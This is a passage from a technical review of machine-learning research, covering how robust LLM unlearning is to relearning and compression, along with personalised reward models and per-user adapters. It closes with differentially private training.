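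By contrast, zeroth-order training alone lost more retain-set knowledge here but kept much more general ability. This depends on the unlearning method. With RMU on WMDP, the average score on three general tests fell from 53.3 to 41.5 under zeroth-order training and to 48.9 under the hybrid, but did not fall under Adam.

The ranking of optimisers also changes with the loss. With gradient difference as the loss, 1-bit Adam ended at a copying score of 11.8 on news after compression, and the hybrid ended at 19.0. On the books, randomised smoothing ended at 0.6 with gradient difference, far better than its 34.5 with NPO.

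On WMDP, Lang and colleagues compared accuracy after several rounds of relearning on a few dozen forget examples. The hybrid did better than Adam, 1-bit Adam and SAM with both RMU and NPO. Zeroth-order training alone did poorly at first but overtook the hybrid as relearning went on. On TOFU's 20-author task, the hybrid unlearned at least as well as Adam before relearning, and the correct answers stayed less likely afterwards than with Adam. Zeroth-order training again unlearned less at first, but relearning reversed less of its effect.

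### How far the evidence goes

Training settings differed between the optimisers. On the books data, the first-order methods made one pass with a learning rate of at most $10^{-5}$. The zeroth-order and hybrid methods ran for 1,000 steps with a learning rate of up to $5\times10^{-5}$, and their best checkpoint was chosen by performance on the retain set. On WMDP, the first-order methods ran for 150 steps and the others for 400. Longer training at a higher rate could move the weights further and so protect them from rounding, whatever the optimiser's grade. A fair test would match how far the weights move under each optimiser, or at least give Adam the same range of settings.

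Most of these experiments also used models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and larger models may store and recover knowledge differently. Three researchers co-wrote all four papers on SOUL, SAM, ILU and optimiser grade, so these papers don't independently confirm one another. The 2026 paper on low-rank adaptation supports the finding that 4-bit compression undoes unlearning, but it isn't a replication of the hybrid. Lang and colleagues note that they didn't test Muon, and that nobody yet knows whether simpler optimisers make other kinds of training more robust.

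Fixed relearning budgets are perhaps the most serious limitation. A test that stops after 100 steps can't distinguish a model that has lost the material from one that needs 200 steps to recover it. The results with SAM varied with the budget, from 30% accuracy on the biology questions with the fewest relearning examples to 55% with the most. A more useful test would compare the effort needed to recover the material with the effort needed to teach it to a model that had never seen it.

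### Filtering the data or training a new model

That comparison suggests keeping the material out of the model from the start instead. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) proposed filtering the pretraining data to make open-weight models resistant to tampering. If the filter works, the model has no hidden knowledge for relearning to recover, so an attacker has to supply the missing material and teach it from scratch. But a developer has to choose what to filter before pretraining, so filtering can't help with later deletion requests unless the model is retrained. It may also miss documents that give the same information in other words.

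Distillation can start from a finished model. The developer first applies unlearning to that model, then trains a new model, the student, to reproduce its output probabilities. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that these probabilities replace the actual next token as the target. The student never receives the old weights, so it can't directly acquire knowledge that remains in them but doesn't affect the outputs. It can still learn anything the unlearned model reveals in its outputs, and it will lack abilities that the training prompts don't cover.

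Both approaches require far more computation than a short run of NPO. That could be reasonable for a developer about to release weights it can never recall, but much less so for one removing a single person's address. The experiments with SAM, ILU and the hybrid compare unlearning methods with one another, so they don't show how much of the benefit of filtering or distillation a better optimiser could provide with less computation.

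## 2023 to 2026: one reward for everyone or one for each user

InstructGPT and DPO both pool everybody's comparisons and fit a single reward to them. Suppose 60% of users always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a long one. Bradley–Terry, which turns reward gaps into choice probabilities, fits the pooled choices with a gap of log 1.5, about 0.41, in favour of short answers. If the reference model gives the two answers equal probability, the optimal policy depends on the KL penalty weight $\beta$ like this:

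| $\beta$ | Odds of short against long | Share of short answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |
| 0.02 | about 600 million to 1 | almost 100% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, users who want long answers get them about 2% of the time. A policy conditioned on the user could give everyone the length they prefer.

The pooled data, and so the fitted gap, would be the same if every user hardly cared about length and picked the short answer 60% of the time. The policy would then do almost no harm.

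### What pooled comparisons measure

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls anything that affects a comparison but isn't an input to the reward model "hidden context". An example is who made the comparison. The paper proves that a single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs.

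The loss shows why. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who choose $a$ over $b$, then at the minimum (leaving out a small regularisation term) every answer $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_{b\ne a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big) = \sum_{b\ne a}p(a,b)$$

The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for $a$, and it rises with $r(a)$. An answer with more wins therefore gets a higher reward.

This can overrule a majority. For example, if a third answer that is long and rambling is added, the 60% may rank the short answer first, the long one second and the rambling one last, while the 40% rank the long answer first, the rambling one second and the short one last.

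| | Wins against short | Wins against long | Wins against rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The fitted reward now puts the long answer 0.31 above the short one. At $\beta = 0.1$, starting again from equal probabilities, the optimal policy gives the long answer 21 times as often as the short one, although most users rank the short one first. The majority could reverse this by falsely claiming to prefer the rambling answer to the long one, which would change the averages to 60% for short, 40% for long and 50% for rambling. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count is known for this incentive to misreport.

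Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of its users have high incomes and lose 1 point when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning it benefits users by 1.2 points on average, but responses that do so lose 80% of comparisons, so training removes the information.

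They proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. The two rankings agree if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, and a mild technical condition also holds. The Pell Grant violates the same-distribution condition because people disagree about it far more than about most answers.

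Their partial remedy is a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The text of the answers explained 89% and 77% of the variation in scores when they trained on each part alone, but only 53% when they combined the two, so the method detected the disagreement. On jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. Ranking answers by the low end of the spread reduced this to 13%, but accuracy on helpfulness fell by 2 points.

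A wide spread still doesn't reveal which user wants which answer. For that, the trainer has to record who made each comparison.

### A vector for each user

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* that a separate reward model for each user needed over 500 comparisons from that user to work fully. Other methods therefore train most of the model on everyone's data and personalise only a small part.

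In personalised RLHF, which Xinyu Li, Lipton and Leqi proposed in 2024, the personal part is a vector $e_u$ that the policy receives along with the prompt. A small user model produces the vector and learns jointly with the language model. With DPO, the implicit reward $\hat r_u$ then depends on the user, and the loss for one comparison by user $u$ is

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r_u(y_w)-\hat r_u(y_l)\big), \qquad \hat r_u(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,e_u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

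In the simplest version, gradients from everyone's comparisons update the model's weights $\theta$, but only a user's own comparisons update that user's vector $e_u$. People who choose short answers therefore end up with different vectors from people who choose long ones. A new user has no vector until training produces one.

Variational preference learning (VPL), by Poddar and colleagues (2024), infers the vector instead. An encoder network reads a user's comparisons $D_u$ and outputs a probability distribution $q(z\mid D_u)$ over possible vectors $z$, and the reward model takes $z$ as an extra input. The standard loss for such a variational model is

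$$L = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\Big[-\sum_{D_u}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\Big] + \kappa\,\text{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_u)\,\Vert\,p(z)\big)$$

where $p(z)$ is a fixed distribution, usually a normal one. The first term favours vectors that explain the user's choices. The second keeps the distribution from shrinking to a point, so the reward model also has to work for vectors between those of the users it has seen. A new user needs no training, only one pass through the encoder.

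### Personal weights on shared rewards

Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, writes each user's reward as a weighted sum:

$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J}\lambda_{u,j}\,\phi_j(x,y)$$

One network computes the base rewards $\phi_j$ for everybody, and each user has $J$ weights $\lambda_{u,j}$ for them. The 60/40 split needs only one base reward, which gives short answers +1 and long ones −1. Users who like short answers get a positive weight, and users who like long ones get a negative weight.

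PReF learns the base rewards and the weights of the users in the training data together from the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, without anyone deciding in advance what each base reward represents. This is harder than fitting one reward because the weights and base rewards are multiplied together. Doubling every weight and halving every base reward leaves the loss unchanged, and if both start near zero, both gradients are near zero too.

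Shenfeld and colleagues therefore begin with a table of choices, with one row per user and one column per pair of answers. A singular value decomposition finds the best approximation of this table using $J$ numbers per row and $J$ per column. They train the network to reproduce the column numbers, then refine everything with gradient descent and a penalty on large weights. Without this initialisation, results varied much more between random seeds.

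*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same factorisation with a simpler network. It freezes an existing reward model and learns only a linear map from that model's 4,096-number summary of an answer to the base rewards. A user's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so LoRe needs two base rewards for the 60/40 split, one for short answers and one for long.

### Estimating the weights from a few answers

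For a new user, the base rewards stay fixed. Let $\Delta_s$ be the vector of differences in base rewards between the answer the user chose in question $s$ and the one they rejected. PReF finds the weights by minimising

$$-\sum_s\log\sigma(\lambda\cdot\Delta_s) + \frac{\kappa}{2}\lVert\lambda\rVert^2$$

This is logistic regression with six or eight unknowns in the main experiments, and it has a single minimum. With one base reward and ten questions whose answers differ by 1 in score, a user who picks the higher-scoring answer every time would get an infinite weight without the penalty, but with $\kappa = 1$ the estimate is 1.63.

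Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons, but PReF can use ten for a new user because it has already learned its base rewards from other users' choices. In its larger experiment, it learned them from a dataset of about 110,000 choices.

PReF also selects the questions. It keeps a matrix of what the answers so far have revealed,

$$H = \kappa I + \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,\Delta_s\Delta_s^{\top}$$

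where $p_s$ is the predicted probability of the user's choice. The uncertainty about a new question with difference $\Delta$ is $\sqrt{\Delta^{\top}H^{-1}\Delta}$. Suppose there are two base rewards, for brevity and formality, and the user has answered four questions that differed only in brevity by 1. With $\kappa = 1$ and every $p_s$ at 0.5, $H$ has 2 on the diagonal for brevity and 1 for formality. Another question about brevity has an uncertainty of 0.71 and one about formality has 1, so PReF asks about formality. The factor $p_s(1-p_s)$ means that a question with a predictable answer adds little.

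PReF then generates two answers that differ as much as possible in the most uncertain direction. In tests with simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

Many sets of weights can still be plausible after a user has answered a few questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises PReF and LoRe for using a single estimate of each user's weights and for fitting new users in isolation. PReF uses the uncertainty in its estimate to choose questions, but not to score responses afterwards.

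### Ten answers and a 67% win rate

The abstract of the PReF paper reports that 10 answers from a user are enough to personalise a model, and that people preferred the results to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. These figures come from different experiments.

The ten-answer results use simulated users. In one dataset, GPT-4o simulated 84 users, each with two traits, such as a liking for formal and concise answers. In the other, it simulated users based on profiles from PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations with language models and their ratings. On the PRISM profiles, personalised answers beat the starting model's 76.7% of the time after 5 choices and 80.2% after 10. Answers generated with system prompts that the real participants had written for themselves won 61.9% of the time. A language model also judged these comparisons, so the win rates don't directly measure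 what people prefer.

The 67% figure comes from a test by Shenfeld and colleagues with 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, mostly in science and engineering. Each volunteer chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set the weights. For the other 15 prompts, one answer came from GPT-4o, told to write a single short paragraph, and the other was a revision of that answer. GPT-4o had written many revisions in random styles, and PReF picked the one with the highest reward for that volunteer.

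The 95% confidence interval runs from 57.4% to 76.6%. That is about twice as wide as 420 independent choices would give, which fits the finding that some volunteers almost always chose the personalised answer while others were close to indifferent. The volunteers preferred the revised answers, but the study did not compare them with revisions chosen for somebody else. Some of the 67% may therefore come from styles that most of these volunteers would have liked.

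### Sharing half of a LoRA adapter

PReF and LoRe assume that a user's reward is a weighted sum of shared rewards. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, put the shared structure into the reward model's weights instead. (Personal weights for the language model itself are a separate approach.) Their method, P-ShareLoRA, gives user $i$ the adapter

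$$\Delta W_i = BA_i$$

with the same $B$ for everybody and a personal $A_i$. Placing all the users' changes side by side gives $B\,[A_1, A_2, \ldots, A_N]$, a very wide matrix whose rank is at most the adapter's rank $k$. Every user's change must therefore use the same $k$ directions, although each user can combine them differently.

For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and rank 8, a separate adapter for each user has 65,536 parameters. Sharing $B$ among 1,000 users roughly halves this to about 32,800 per user, because $A_i$ is as large as $B$. Full fine-tuning would need 16.8 million per user.

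Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse a user's policy is than the best one for that user's true reward. With high probability, the gap is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{E_{\text{shared}} + E_{\text{own}} + E_{\text{tail}} + b_i}$$

- $E_{\text{shared}}$ is the error in estimating the common directions, which falls as users supply more comparisons.
- $E_{\text{own}}$ is the error in the user's own $A_i$, and only that user's comparisons reduce it.
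- $E_{\text{tail}}$ grows with the variation among all users that the $k$ directions don't capture.
- $b_i$ is the squared distance between the change that user $i$ really needs and the best shared approximation to it.

More comparisons per user can't remove the last two terms. The number of comparisons required from each user also grows in proportion to the size of $A_i$, so the guarantee is of little use for a user who answers ten questions.

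The experiment had plenty of data per person, with 5,373 training comparisons from each of the five most active labellers of Stiennon and colleagues' Reddit summaries. P-ShareLoRA predicted 74.65% of their choices with Llama-3 8B, compared with 73.25% for the earlier method that Liu and colleagues treat as the state of the art. With GPT-J 6B, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. The best version for each model first trained one adapter on everybody's data and then split it by user. The experiment tested only the reward models, whereas the guarantee is about policies trained with extra caution against errors in the reward.

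### Who falls outside the shared structure

A low-rank approximation keeps the directions in which users vary most as a group. Suppose 1,000 users each care about length with a strength of +1 or −1, and ten of them also care about metric units with a strength of 3. The sum of squares is 1,000 for length and 90 for units. If the model has room for only one direction, it keeps length, and no choice of weights can express a preference for metric units, which the ten care about most. Giving each user a separate reward can therefore still favour the majority, whose preferences determine what any user's reward can include.

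A preference that nobody in the training data has can't appear in the base rewards. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) formally requires the observed users to differ enough to reveal the shared directions that matter for later recommendations. PReF and LoRe also keep a user's weights the same for every prompt, so they can represent someone who wants short answers about code and long ones about health only if the base rewards already make that distinction.

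Tests on simulated users can hide these problems. Bose and colleagues measured how often LoRe and other methods predicted the choices of new users:

| Correct predictions for new users (%) | Simulated users | Reddit labellers | PRISM participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons from each new user | 9 | 50 | about 4 |
| Existing reward model | 76.1 | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| One pooled reward | 86.4 | 64.3 | 61.0 |
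| VPL | 86.5 | 62.7 | 58.2 |
| PAL | 86.5 | 63.8 | 59.0 |
| LoRe | 93.3 | 66.7 | 71.0 |

PAL scores an answer by its distance from a user's ideal point. The simulated users' preferences are weighted sums of ten existing reward models, which is the structure LoRe assumes. LoRe's 93.3% shows that it can recover this structure when it exists, but is little evidence about whether people's preferences have it. The simulated pairs were also easy because each contained the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight answers.

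The results from real users are better evidence. LoRe gained 10 points over the pooled reward on PRISM but only 2.4 on the Reddit summaries, where it had far more comparisons per person. VPL and PAL did worse than the pooled reward on both. No method could reach 100%, because people aren't perfectly consistent, and these results don't show how much of the error comes from that inconsistency and how much from preferences the base rewards don't capture.

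Users simulated by a language model have a related weakness. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) argues that their answers match what a profile suggests much more closely than the answers of real people with that profile do. That makes simulated users easier to describe with a few numbers. Shenfeld and colleagues found little gain beyond six base rewards on PRISM, but the choices in that experiment were simulated, and real people may need more. They simulated the choices because PReF needs several people to judge the same pair of answers, and the original PRISM data and most other datasets lack such judgments.

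### Testing personal reward models in 2026

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) starts from LoRe's shared base rewards and separates the preferences users have in common from those on which they differ.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Every question comes with a rubric of what that user wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to satisfy the rubric and another to avoid satisfying it, and a reward model passes if it scores the first higher. Human annotators checked both answers. On a scale of 1 to 5 for meeting the user's needs, the answers written to satisfy the rubric averaged about 4.9 and the others about 1.5.

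The best score in any category was 75.94%, by Gemini 3 Flash itself. The models received no information about the user in these runs, so they could only guess from general quality. This helps somewhat, because the annotators also rated the rejected answers lower for helpfulness, at about 4.3 to 4.6 against 4.9 or more for the chosen ones. The score therefore measures how well a single reward for everyone can do on this test. It doesn't measure how well any model personalises, although Ma and colleagues treat it as a sign that reward models struggle with personal preferences.

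Reward models designed for personalisation did no better. VPL scored between 58% and 67% depending on the category, and PAL was close to chance at 49% to 51%. The comparison puts these methods at a disadvantage, because the benchmark has only one question per user and Ma and colleagues had to adapt the methods to that. The benchmark also can't test learning from several choices by the same person, which is how PReF and LoRe work, and neither was tested.

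Ma and colleagues also tried giving the reward models each user's earlier questions, but this lowered their accuracy. They had more success with a second model, trained with ordinary next-token loss to turn those questions into a list of what the user probably wants. With the list as input, the reward models regained the lost accuracy and often did better than with no information about the user.

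## 2024 to 2026: training and storing a separate adaptation for each user

A personal reward can score answers, but the language model still has to write one that suits the user. The simplest approach is to put the user's past texts, ratings or choices in the prompt. All users then share the same weights, so the developer trains nothing and stores only text. However, the model has to process that text again with every query, and irrelevant parts can make its answers worse. Researchers have therefore tried storing the user's habits in weights, or training the model to make better use of its prompt.

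### One adapter per user

Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, trained a LoRA adapter for every user. They call the method OPPU, for "One PEFT Per User", where PEFT means parameter-efficient fine-tuning. If $H_u$ is the user's history and $\theta$ the shared, frozen weights, training solves

$$\min_{\Delta_u}\ -\sum_{(x,y)\in H_u}\log P_{\theta+\Delta_u}(y\mid x)$$

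OPPU applies SFT to one person's data. It first trains the shared model on the same task with other users' data, so the personal adapter has to learn only how this user differs from them. When a user's history doesn't match the task, OPPU trains the adapter on the raw text of that history with the next-token loss. For example, the task may be to rephrase a text in the user's style, while the history contains only their old tweets.

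The adapters have rank 8 and change two attention matrices in each of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B. Each of these 64 matrices is 4,096 by 4,096 and needs 65,536 numbers, so one adapter contains about 4.2 million. That is 0.06% of the model. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, give exact counts for two models small enough for phones. At 2 bytes per number, the storage is:

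| | Numbers per user | One user | A million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, rank 4 | 630,272 | 1.3 MB | 1.3 TB |
| Gemma 3 1B, rank 32 | 5,009,920 | 10.0 MB | 10.0 TB |
| Llama-2-7B, rank 8 | 4,194,304 | 8.4 MB | 8.4 TB |
| Full copy of Llama-2-7B | about 6.7 billion | 13.5 GB | 13,500 TB |

A user history of 3,200 tokens takes about 13 KB at 4 bytes per token, or 13 GB for a million users. Adapters need at least a hundred times as much storage, but a few terabytes is still not much for a large company.

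Training time is a bigger problem. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, measured an average of 20.4 seconds to train one OPPU adapter. Training adapters for a million users one after another would take about 237 days, and the adapters would need retraining as the users' habits changed.

### Adapters against prompts on LaMP

LaMP is a set of tests in which a model predicts one person's behaviour or imitates their writing. The OPPU experiments used seven of its tasks and the 100 users with the longest histories. The average history ranged from 56 items for movie tags to 960 for product ratings. The prompts contained either up to four items retrieved from the user's history, or a written profile with or without one retrieved item. The shared model had been trained on other users with each kind of prompt.

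The table gives the best result for each approach. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a generated text shares with what the user really wrote.

| | No personalisation | Best prompt | Adapter only | Best prompt with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation (% correct) | 65.9 | 75.6 | 68.3 | 79.7 |
| News category (% correct) | 78.7 | 83.2 | 81.0 | 83.8 |
| Movie tag (% correct) | 47.8 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 64.8 |
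| Product rating (average error, lower is better) | 0.223 | 0.214 | 0.179 | 0.143 |
| News headline (ROUGE-1) | 18.6 | 19.8 | 19.1 | 19.9 |
| Paper title (ROUGE-1) | 47.6 | 51.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Rephrased tweet (ROUGE-1) | 52.7 | 57.7 | 53.9 | 58.1 |

Combining an adapter with a prompt gave the best results on every task, but an adapter alone did worse than the best prompt on five of the seven. Some of the tests are small. The citation task has 123 questions, so the gain from 75.6% to 79.7% is five more correct answers. On the rating task, the total error over 112 reviews fell from 24 stars to 16.

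Adapters are more useful when the user's history contains nothing close to the current query. Tan and colleagues tested this by keeping only the 100 history items least similar to the query. With one retrieved item in the prompt, accuracy on citations dropped from 65.9% to 62.6%, worse than with no personalisation. With an adapter and no retrieval, accuracy stayed at 68.3%. An adapter can learn a user's general habits from items that would be useless as examples for the current query.

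### Merging a few shared adapters

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, had earlier trained adapters for preferences instead of people. They chose three pairs of opposites: simple or expert, concise or detailed, and friendly or unfriendly. Using PPO and comparisons made by GPT-4, they trained a separate policy for each of the six preferences. A user picks one from each pair, and the system averages the weights of the three policies:

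$$\theta_u = \sum_j w_j\theta_j, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Six training runs therefore cover eight combinations. With ten pairs, 20 runs would cover 1,024 combinations. The developer stores the same few adapters regardless of the number of users, plus a short list of weights for each user.

Averaging has two side effects. Three policies with equal weights each contribute only a third of the change they learned. And with LoRA, the system has to average the products $BA$. If it averages the factors of two adapters separately, it gets

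$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(B_1A_1 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1 + B_2A_2\right)$$

which halves the intended average and adds two cross terms that nobody trained.

The baseline was the original model with the three preferences stated in its prompt. Across 50 test prompts and eight combinations of preferences, excluding ties, human judges preferred the merged model 62.5% of the time and GPT-4 preferred it 55% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the merged model because Jang and colleagues selected the trained policies by their reward on the same 50 prompts.

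The researchers also trained a single model with PPO on all eight combinations, with the preferences stated in the prompt. People preferred this model to the merged one 56% of the time, although GPT-4's judgments slightly favoured the merged one. When the researchers added two more styles, this model needed retraining on 16 combinations, while merging required only two new policies. Ordinary RLHF beat all the personalised methods when GPT-4 judged general helpfulness instead of the stated preferences.

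### Mixing probabilities while decoding

A system can also combine the policies' output probabilities without changing their parameters. Bose and colleagues, whose method LoRe gives each user a set of weights over shared base rewards, cite earlier work that trains one policy per reward and combines the policies at inference time for any set of weights.

The formula for the KL-penalised optimum shows why this can work. If each $\pi_j$ is the optimum for its own reward $r_j$, with the same reference model and $\beta$, and the user's weights add up to 1, then

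$$\prod_j \pi_j(y)^{w_j}\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\sum_j w_j r_j(y)/\beta}$$

The right side is the optimum for the user's weighted reward. Suppose one policy assigns a probability of 80% to a short answer and 20% to a long one, and another assigns them 10% and 90%. With equal weights, the products are $\sqrt{0.8\times0.1}\approx0.28$ and $\sqrt{0.2\times0.9}\approx0.42$, so the short answer has a probability of 40% after rescaling them to sum to 1. Weights of 0.75 on the first policy and 0.25 on the second raise this to 62%.

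The result is exact for whole answers. A real system has to mix the policies one token at a time, which is only an approximation and requires running all of them for every token.

### Training a model to learn from a few choices

Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, keep the user's choices in the prompt but train the model to use them. This is meta-learning, with each user as a separate small learning problem. At each step, the trainer picks a user, puts some of that user's choices $D_u$ in the prompt, and computes the loss on a different choice by the same user:

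$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_u\,\mathbb{E}_{D_u,\,(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[L_{\text{pref}}(x,y_w,y_l\mid D_u)\big]$$

Here $L_{\text{pref}}$ is a preference loss such as DPO's or IPO's. The weights learn a general way to infer a person's tastes, so the model needs no further training for a new user. Ten choices, each between two answers, can distinguish at most $2^{10}$, or 1,024, kinds of user. In one version, the model first writes a description of the user and then bases its answer on that description.

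Few datasets contain many choices from each of many people, so Singh and colleagues generated over a million choices with language models. They found that the simulated users had to differ from one another and that each had to be consistent. If a user's description was too vague to determine a choice, they had a model refine the description until it was specific enough.

The trained model's answers beat those of an unpersonalised model 87% of the time for simulated users and 70% for real people. A model without meta-learning might also have improved from seeing the same choices, so these figures don't measure the benefit of meta-learning alone.

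### A network that writes the adapter

A hypernetwork is a network whose output is the weights of another network. Tan and colleagues use one in Profile-to-PEFT (P2P), their faster alternative to OPPU:

1. The language model summarises the user's history, and a search adds the items most relevant to the current query.
2. A separate model turns this text into a vector.
3. For each weight matrix, a small network takes the vector and a code for the matrix's position, and outputs $A$ and $B$.

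The hypernetwork trains on many users at once. It generates an adapter from a user's earlier history, and the gradient of the SFT loss on that user's later texts passes back through the adapter to update the hypernetwork. Training took about 7.5 hours, and generating each new adapter then took 0.57 seconds. The method saves time overall after about 1,450 users.

The tests used Qwen2.5-7B on LaMP and LongLaMP, which has longer writing tasks. One group of test users was chosen at random, and the other contained the users least like those in training.

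| | Classification, random users (%) | ROUGE-1, random users | Classification, dissimilar users (%) | ROUGE-1, dissimilar users | Time per query, random users (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 50.5 | 28.7 | 53.2 | 29.4 | 32 |
| Profile in prompt | 56.5 | 31.2 | 56.2 | 32.9 | 67 |
| Full history in prompt | 57.5 | 31.0 | 57.5 | 33.4 | 462 |
| Own adapter (OPPU) | 56.8 | 30.1 | 52.8 | 30.5 | 36 |
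| Generated adapter (P2P) | 58.0 | 32.2 | 58.1 | 32.6 | 40 |

Generated adapters did about as well as putting the full history in the prompt, and the model answered more than ten times as fast with them. The hypernetwork that generates the adapters was also trained on other users' examples of these tasks, which the prompting methods apparently lacked. Training it on more varied users, drawn from 50 clusters instead of 10, clearly improved the results, while adding more users made little difference.

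The search in step 1 depends on the query, so P2P's full version produces a different adapter for each query. With the summary alone, a developer could store one fixed adapter per user, but accuracy for dissimilar users fell from 58.1% to 56.2%.

### Eight examples on a phone

Augenstein and colleagues designed a hypernetwork that generates adapters on phones. A high-end phone has 12 to 16 GB of memory in total, and one current language model for phones takes up 3.2 GB even with 4-bit weights. Generating an adapter only requires running networks forwards, whereas fine-tuning also needs memory for gradients. The phone's own language model processes the user's examples, and each matrix in the adapter is a weighted combination of 16 learned matrices. During training, the hypernetwork also learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a model that has the examples in its prompt.

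Every method got the same eight examples per user. As in FSPO, the prompting baseline had practised using other people's examples. These are the ROUGE-1 scores for Gemma 3 1B with rank-4 adapters:

| | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | Paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.1 | 22.9 | 5.4 |
| One adapter for everybody | 33.1 | 26.7 | 41.2 |
| One adapter, examples in prompt | 32.6 | 23.1 | 41.0 |
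| Own fine-tuned adapter | 33.3 | 26.8 | 41.3 |
| Generated adapter | 34.1 | 27.7 | 41.7 |

Most of the improvement came from the single shared adapter, which learned the task. On reviews it added 10 points, and a generated adapter added one more point. Prompting did better with Gemma 1 2B and rank 32, where its score of 34.2 on reviews fell between those of the shared adapter (33.7) and generated adapters (34.6).

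The ranking also depends on the metric. On reviews and Reddit posts, putting examples in the prompt always gave the lowest cross-entropy, meaning it best predicted what users wrote. For Reddit posts, the generated adapters in the table improved ROUGE-1 for 79% of users but cross-entropy for only 19%.

As a check, the researchers gave each user an adapter generated from another user's examples. The review score fell to 31.9, below the shared adapter's 33.1, so the adapters do contain information about the user.

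Google's Android system for on-device models supports LoRA adapters, according to Augenstein and colleagues. This makes personal adapters technically possible on phones, but it doesn't show that any deployed assistant trains or generates them.

### Overfitting and forgetting

Eight examples are very little data for an adapter with 630,272 parameters. The fine-tuned adapters in the phone experiment were trained for only two Adam steps at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, so no parameter could change by much more than 0.0002. This limited both overfitting and learning, which may explain why these adapters gained so little.

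Longer training can leave a model worse than it started. In the P2P experiments, personal adapters lowered ROUGE-1 from 28.3 to 20.8 on a topic-writing task and from 37.6 to 35.3 on rephrasing tweets. Tan and colleagues didn't isolate the cause. Forgetting is a plausible explanation for the tweet result, because a model trained on a user's finished tweets learns to write tweets but not to preserve the meaning of a given text. In the earlier OPPU experiments, where the shared model was first trained on the task, personal adapters improved the rephrased tweets.

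A personal adapter can be the best choice when a user has more data. On product ratings, where user histories are long, personal adapters had an average error of 0.28, compared with 0.34 for putting the full history in the prompt and 0.38 for generated adapters.

Augenstein and colleagues expect that only fine-tuning would help a user unlike anyone in the training data, because a hypernetwork relies on similarities between people. P2P's results for dissimilar users support this only in part. Adapters fine-tuned for each of these users beat generated ones on three of ten tasks (ratings, abstracts and reviews).

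### Private text and differential privacy

Small adapters can still memorise private text. The smallest in the storage table is 1.3 MB, about a hundred times the size of the history it might learn from. Tan and colleagues warn that someone might reverse-engineer an adapter to learn about its user, though they didn't test this. Keeping the adapter on the user's device reduces the risk.

Shared components are a different problem. A common adapter or a hypernetwork learns from many people and then goes to everybody, so text that it memorised could reach strangers. User-level differential privacy limits how much any one person can affect the result. Differentially private SGD changes each training step as follows:

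1. Compute one gradient $g_i$ from each sampled user's data.
2. Clip it to a maximum length $C$.
3. Add the clipped gradients together, add random noise, and divide by the number of users $n$.

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\right)$$

Removing one person changes the sum by at most $C$, and the noise hides a change of that size. Formally, for any set of possible outcomes $S$ and any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one person's data,

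$$P(M(D)\in S)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(M(D')\in S)+\delta$$

where $M$ is the whole training procedure. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy.

Both changes can lower quality. Clipping reduces the influence of users with large gradients, often the ones the model predicts worst. The noise has a length of about $\sigma C\sqrt{d}/n$, where $d$ is the number of trained weights. For the rank-4 adapter on Gemma 3 1B, with $\sigma = C = 1$, the noise compares with the averaged gradient like this:

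| Users per step | Length of noise | Greatest possible length of averaged gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 794 | 1 |
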